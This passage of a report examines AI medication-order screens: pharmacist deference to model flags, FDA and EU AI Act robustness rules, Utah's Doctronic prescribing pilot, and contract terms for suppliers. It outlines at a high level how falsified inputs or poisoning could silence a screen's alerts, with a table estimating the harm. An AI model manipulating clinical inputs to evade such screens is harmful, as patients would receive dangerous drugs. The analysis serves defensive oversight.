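The improvement is large, but the study can't show whether pharmacists catch a model's misses, because the model missed nothing. The pharmacists helped by dismissing 10 of its 15 false alarms. They accepted the other five and dismissed one correct alert, which caused the only miss.

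The model's perfect score is also unlikely to carry over to ordinary care. The model had no information on allergies, kidney function or earlier prescriptions, and none of the 213 prescriptions contained a significant drug interaction or a confirmed contraindication. Most of the problems were drugs that didn't fit the recorded diagnosis.

With the model, the average review time fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes, and reviews were shorter for every prescription, including the 136 that the model had not flagged. The pharmacists may have saved time because they no longer had to look up drug information. They may also have examined unflagged prescriptions less carefully, and Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists could do so.

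Similarly, in an earlier Singapore study by Ong and colleagues, pharmacists were less accurate on wrong-dose errors when they had a language model's output, although their overall accuracy rose.

### Correction or deference at Sainte-Justine?

The pharmacists at CHU Sainte-Justine first rated the orders without help, then saw the model's prediction for the whole profile and indicated whether they agreed. The model's F1 score for profiles rose from 0.59 when measured against their unaided ratings to 0.75 when measured against their second answers.

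| | Before: atypical | Before: typical | After: atypical | After: typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile flagged | 195 | 201 | 263 | 133 |
| Profile passed | 66 | 894 | 38 | 922 |

The model's predictions were the same in both comparisons, so the score rose because the pharmacists changed their answers. If the flags drew their attention to unusual drugs they had overlooked, the changes would be corrections. This could explain why they considered 68 more of the flagged profiles atypical.

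Correction is a less convincing explanation for the profiles that the model passed. Pharmacists had found something atypical in 66 of these, but after seeing the prediction, they maintained this for only 38. A prediction of "typical" gives no new fact about the patient and doesn't explain why the order that had caught the pharmacist's attention was normal after all. In relative terms, they dropped 42% of their objections to passed profiles and accepted 34% of the flags they had initially disagreed with. (These are net changes, so more individual answers may have switched.)

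This pattern suggests some deference, but the questions also differed. In the first comparison, a single atypical order made the whole profile atypical. In the second, pharmacists judged the prediction for the whole profile, and some may have decided that one odd order wasn't enough. Hogue and colleagues also found in focus groups that pharmacists did not trust the model's predictions for individual orders, so they were probably not following it blindly. Both correction and deference probably played a part. The rise to 0.75 is therefore good evidence that pharmacists accepted the model's predictions, but weak evidence that the predictions were right.

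In a fairer test, other pharmacists would judge the disputed profiles without seeing the predictions. The test could also include some deliberately wrong predictions, as in the pill trial.

Showing advice only after the pharmacist has decided might reduce deference, but it can also reduce agreement with correct advice. Lester and colleagues cite a study in which veterinary radiologists agreed less with AI advice, correct or not, when it came after their own decision. The pharmacists at Sainte-Justine also rated the orders before seeing the model's answer, and many still moved towards it.

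### Why a missed flag is harder to catch

A pharmacist can check a wrongly flagged dose and dismiss the warning, but has to look for a missed problem among all the orders that passed. At Sainte-Justine, the screen passed 12,001 orders, of which pharmacists considered 465 atypical. A pharmacist would have to read about 26 passed orders to find one atypical order, and truly dangerous orders are probably much rarer. Attention also tends to fade during long, repetitive checks.

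Reviewing unflagged orders also limits the damage an attack can do. Suppose the screen normally flags 90 of 100 dangerous orders. Assume that pharmacists stop 98% of flagged orders and, if they review the rest, 55% of unflagged ones, as in the study by Liu and colleagues. The table shows how many dangerous orders would reach patients.

| | Screen works normally | Attack silences every flag |
|---|---|---|
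| Pharmacists review every order | 6 | 45 |
| Pharmacists skip unflagged orders | 12 | 100 |

If pharmacists review every order, even a completely compromised screen leaves patients no worse off than having no screen, provided that the pharmacists check unflagged orders as carefully as they would without it. If they become less careful, more than 45 dangerous orders would get through. If they skip unflagged orders, as Balestra and colleagues suggested for low-risk batches, no pharmacist will catch the dangerous orders that the screen misses.

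The table also shows why skipping can seem safe. The screen lets through only six more dangerous orders in every 100 when it works normally, which hospital staff might not notice, but 55 more when it is under attack.

Liu and colleagues recommend that alerts supplement a complete review and that hospitals regularly audit unflagged prescriptions. An audit is a useful check on pharmacists' attention, but it can't replace full review. If a hospital audits a random 5% of unflagged orders, it has a 95% chance of missing a single manipulated order. If 20 such orders pass the screen, the audit has a 64% chance of selecting at least one. The auditor must still recognise the problem, and the patient benefits only if that happens before the drug is given.

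## What do regulators require?

Neither US nor EU law currently requires suppliers of order screens to test them with adversarial inputs. US law exempts many order screens from medical-device rules. EU law treats most of them as medical devices, but the AI Act's robustness requirements will not apply to such products until August 2028. For now, a hospital that wants evidence of robustness has to ask for it in the contract.

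### When is an order screen a medical device in the United States?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from 29 January, explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

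1. It does not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

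The four conditions are binding because they come from the statute. The FDA's explanation of them is only a recommendation, and a company may meet the fourth condition in another way. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington sees no fundamental shift toward deregulation in the revised guidance.

Ordinary medication alerts are usually exempt. The FDA's examples include warnings about drug interactions, allergies, beta-blockers for patients with asthma, and low potassium when someone prescribes digoxin. Pharmacists count as health professionals, so an alert can be exempt whether it goes to them or to the prescriber.

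The first condition depends on how often someone takes a measurement. The FDA treats a single potassium result as medical information, but hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern. A screen that checks a dose against the latest creatinine can therefore be exempt. A screen that analyses 48 hours of vital signs, like the model Sun and colleagues attacked, probably cannot be.

The fourth condition is the hardest for machine-learning software to meet. The FDA accepts AI methods but recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results, along with the patient details behind each recommendation. In one of its examples, software trained on 100,000 cases counts as a device, partly because the clinician can't see which variables influenced the advice. Software for urgent decisions also fails the condition, because clinicians don't have time to review the basis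 for its advice.

The table shows how these conditions apply to the main types of order screen. The FDA has not ruled on the specific systems, so the middle column is an interpretation.

| Type of screen | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for interactions, allergies and doses | Exempt | The pharmacist can read the rule and its source |
| Profile anomaly detection, as at CHU Sainte-Justine | Unclear | An anomaly score does not explain why a drug is unusual |
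| Classifier of clinician activity, as in Balestra and colleagues | Unclear | Workstation counts are not medical information about a patient |
| Language model that reads the chart | Unclear | The pharmacist would need to see the facts and sources behind each answer |
| Screen that analyses continuous glucose readings | Device | The readings form a pattern |

A screen that tells pharmacists which orders to skip seems hard to reconcile with the fourth condition, because a pharmacist can't review the basis for an alert that never appears. The guidance does not discuss this case, but the FDA does warn that people who rely on automation may fail to act because nothing prompted them.

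None of the four conditions concerns resistance to attack. The closest recommendation is that software should flag missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. Such a check would catch an empty weight field but not a creatinine of 1.4 that should be 2.0. The government can withdraw an exemption if it finds that a type of software is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, but it must first give notice and allow comments.

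### What does the FDA ask of screens that are devices?

The binding cybersecurity rule for devices is section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which covers those that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. A company applying to market such a device must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, provide a list of software components, and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security. The section does not mention adversarial examples.

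The FDA's guidance is more specific but not binding. Its cybersecurity guidance recommends threat modelling and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices names data poisoning and "model evasion", meaning inputs altered to cause a wrong classification. It also recommends that companies explain how their security tests address the model's risks. The draft sets no minimum score, so a company could follow it without measuring robust recall.

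Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy of attacks, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is also voluntary. Its definitions of evasion, poisoning and prompt injection help a buyer and a supplier agree on what they are testing. It does not certify products or set an acceptable number of missed orders.

### What does Article 15 of the EU AI Act require?

The European Union's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Suppliers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. Three other duties matter for order screens:

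- The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from contact with people or other software.
- If it keeps learning after sale, the supplier must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. This would cover a screen that learned from its own skipped orders.
- It must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its behaviour, with measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate.

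The wording on unauthorised third parties covers a thief who uses a stolen password, but leaves a gap when a prescriber with permission to edit the record falsifies a diagnosis. The duty to withstand errors may still cover the false entry. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. One difficulty is that "appropriate" sets no numerical target for testers. The Act tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually provide one.

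#### Which order screens are high-risk?

An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. An interaction alert that is exempt in the United States can therefore be a regulated device in the EU. Under the current Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions generally needs an outside assessment, so most commercial order screens that use machine learning should be high-risk.

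The AI Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a screen built entirely from fixed rules can be a medical device without falling under Article 15. The medical device rules still require its maker to consider information security.

The EU has postponed the dates on which Article 15 applies:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
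| Uses listed in Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The second row applies to order screens. A screen already on the market by then generally comes under the new duties only if its design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore use an older screen for years without Article 15 applying to it.

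### Utah's exemption for Doctronic

A US state can't change the federal definition of a device, but it can waive its own rules on who may prescribe. Utah did this for Doctronic, whose software checks for interactions, allergies and side effects before renewing a prescription. The exemption lasts 12 months under the contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). The Office can't grant an exemption alone, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, so the state's professional licensing division also took part.

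The software may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a treatment, change one or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases:

1. A physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
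2. The software issues the renewal, and a physician reviews it soon afterwards.
3. The software renews prescriptions by itself, and physicians check a random sample.

Doctronic must report to the state every month, and the state can change or cancel the pilot. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. Doctronic also analysed the cases in which its software and the physicians disagreed, and rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk".

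The same update mentions a report by an outside red team (testers who act as attackers) that found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. The Office replied that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm "to typical users". That is reassuring about accidents but not about deliberate manipulation, since someone trying to manipulate the system is not a typical user.

#### What the first results show

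TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports five months of data. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software sent the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

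These figures matter most for the third phase. Of 1,000 requests, the software would recommend renewing 720, and a physician would want more information for about 65 of those. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) says physicians would review 5% to 10% of renewals in that phase. Even a 10% sample would include only six or seven of the 65, and the patient might already have the drug by the time of the review. Most of these renewals may be harmless, because a request for more information doesn't mean the drug was wrong. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says the reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other.

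The agreement rate provides little evidence about manipulation, because the physicians judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If a patient hid a stomach ulcer, the software and the physician could both approve an anticoagulant. According to minutes of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, its chair, Alan Smith, raised this concern about patients who leave out medical history, intentionally or not.

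#### The medical board's objection

In a letter of 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. They objected that the state had told them about it only after launch, and argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient. The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board in May.

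The state has kept the programme but removed some drugs from the list. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that two were removed, while The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) says "several", including one for irregular heartbeats. In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but in October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, said that a doctor still had to approve each renewal.

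Utah has since approved more pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one from August AI, which will also refill existing prescriptions. Clinicians will check the refills in advance at first. The state consulted the medical board before approving a pilot from Nolla Health, whose software prescribes acne treatments, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

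The federal position on AI prescribing is unsettled. Under FDA guidance, software that gives treatment recommendations to patients is a device, and the agency told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it had authorised no AI chatbots. Utah and Doctronic regard prescribing as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, notes that a bill in Congress would let AI systems prescribe with state approval. The bill would probably be unnecessary if existing law clearly allowed this.

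### Should adversarial testing be compulsory?

Finlayson and colleagues proposed in 2019 that regulators assess resistance to attacks when reviewing medical devices that use machine learning. An article in The Next Web makes a similar argument about Utah. Doctronic had told the state that its software matched clinicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but agreement on ordinary cases does not show how the software handles manipulated ones. The article argues that the FDA should judge safety because Utah's AI office must also encourage innovation.

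The main counterargument is that delay also harms patients. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, Doctronic's founders say that "the status quo is the biggest risk". They have a commercial interest, but their point also applies to order screens. A hospital that waited a year for a certificate would go a year without the corrections that screens such as MedAware already prompt.

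Cost is a weaker objection to compulsory testing for small models, where most of the expense is pharmacists' time. Testing a language model costs more, and a supplier that updates its product every month would have to repeat the tests. A compulsory test that took months to approve could discourage useful updates.

The case for testing the screen before using it depends on how much the hospital relies on it. As long as pharmacists review every order as carefully as before, testing can continue while the screen is in use. A hospital that wants pharmacists to skip the orders the screen passes should have the test results first.

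### What to ask a supplier for

Since the law leaves so much open, a hospital should put the following in its contract:

- **Inputs:** a list of every field the screen reads, where it comes from, and what happens when a value is missing or out of date.
- **Test results:** robust recall at a stated number of alerts, with the changes the supplier tried. The hospital also needs permission to attack a test copy and share the results with other hospitals.
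- **Training data:** where past orders came from, who labelled them, and whether rejected orders count as normal practice.
- **Updates:** notice before any change to the model, rules or thresholds, and access to the old version for comparison. If the product uses another company's language model, the same terms should cover that model.
- **Records:** a log of the data the screen received for each order, including the orders it passed. Without this, nobody can investigate a missed alert.
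- **Outside payments:** disclosure of any money from drug companies or insurers connected with an alert, given what happened at Practice Fusion.
- **Incidents and liability:** a deadline for reporting attacks, and a clear statement of who pays if a manipulated input leads to harm.

Utah's experience supports the clauses on updates and liability. TechTarget summarises a commentary by Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, who found Utah's contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries caused by prescribing errors. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a supplier significantly changes an accepted product with less scrutiny than it first received. The state later said it had updated the terms to clarify liability. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get such changes from a large supplier, so it may do better to negotiate jointly with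 others.
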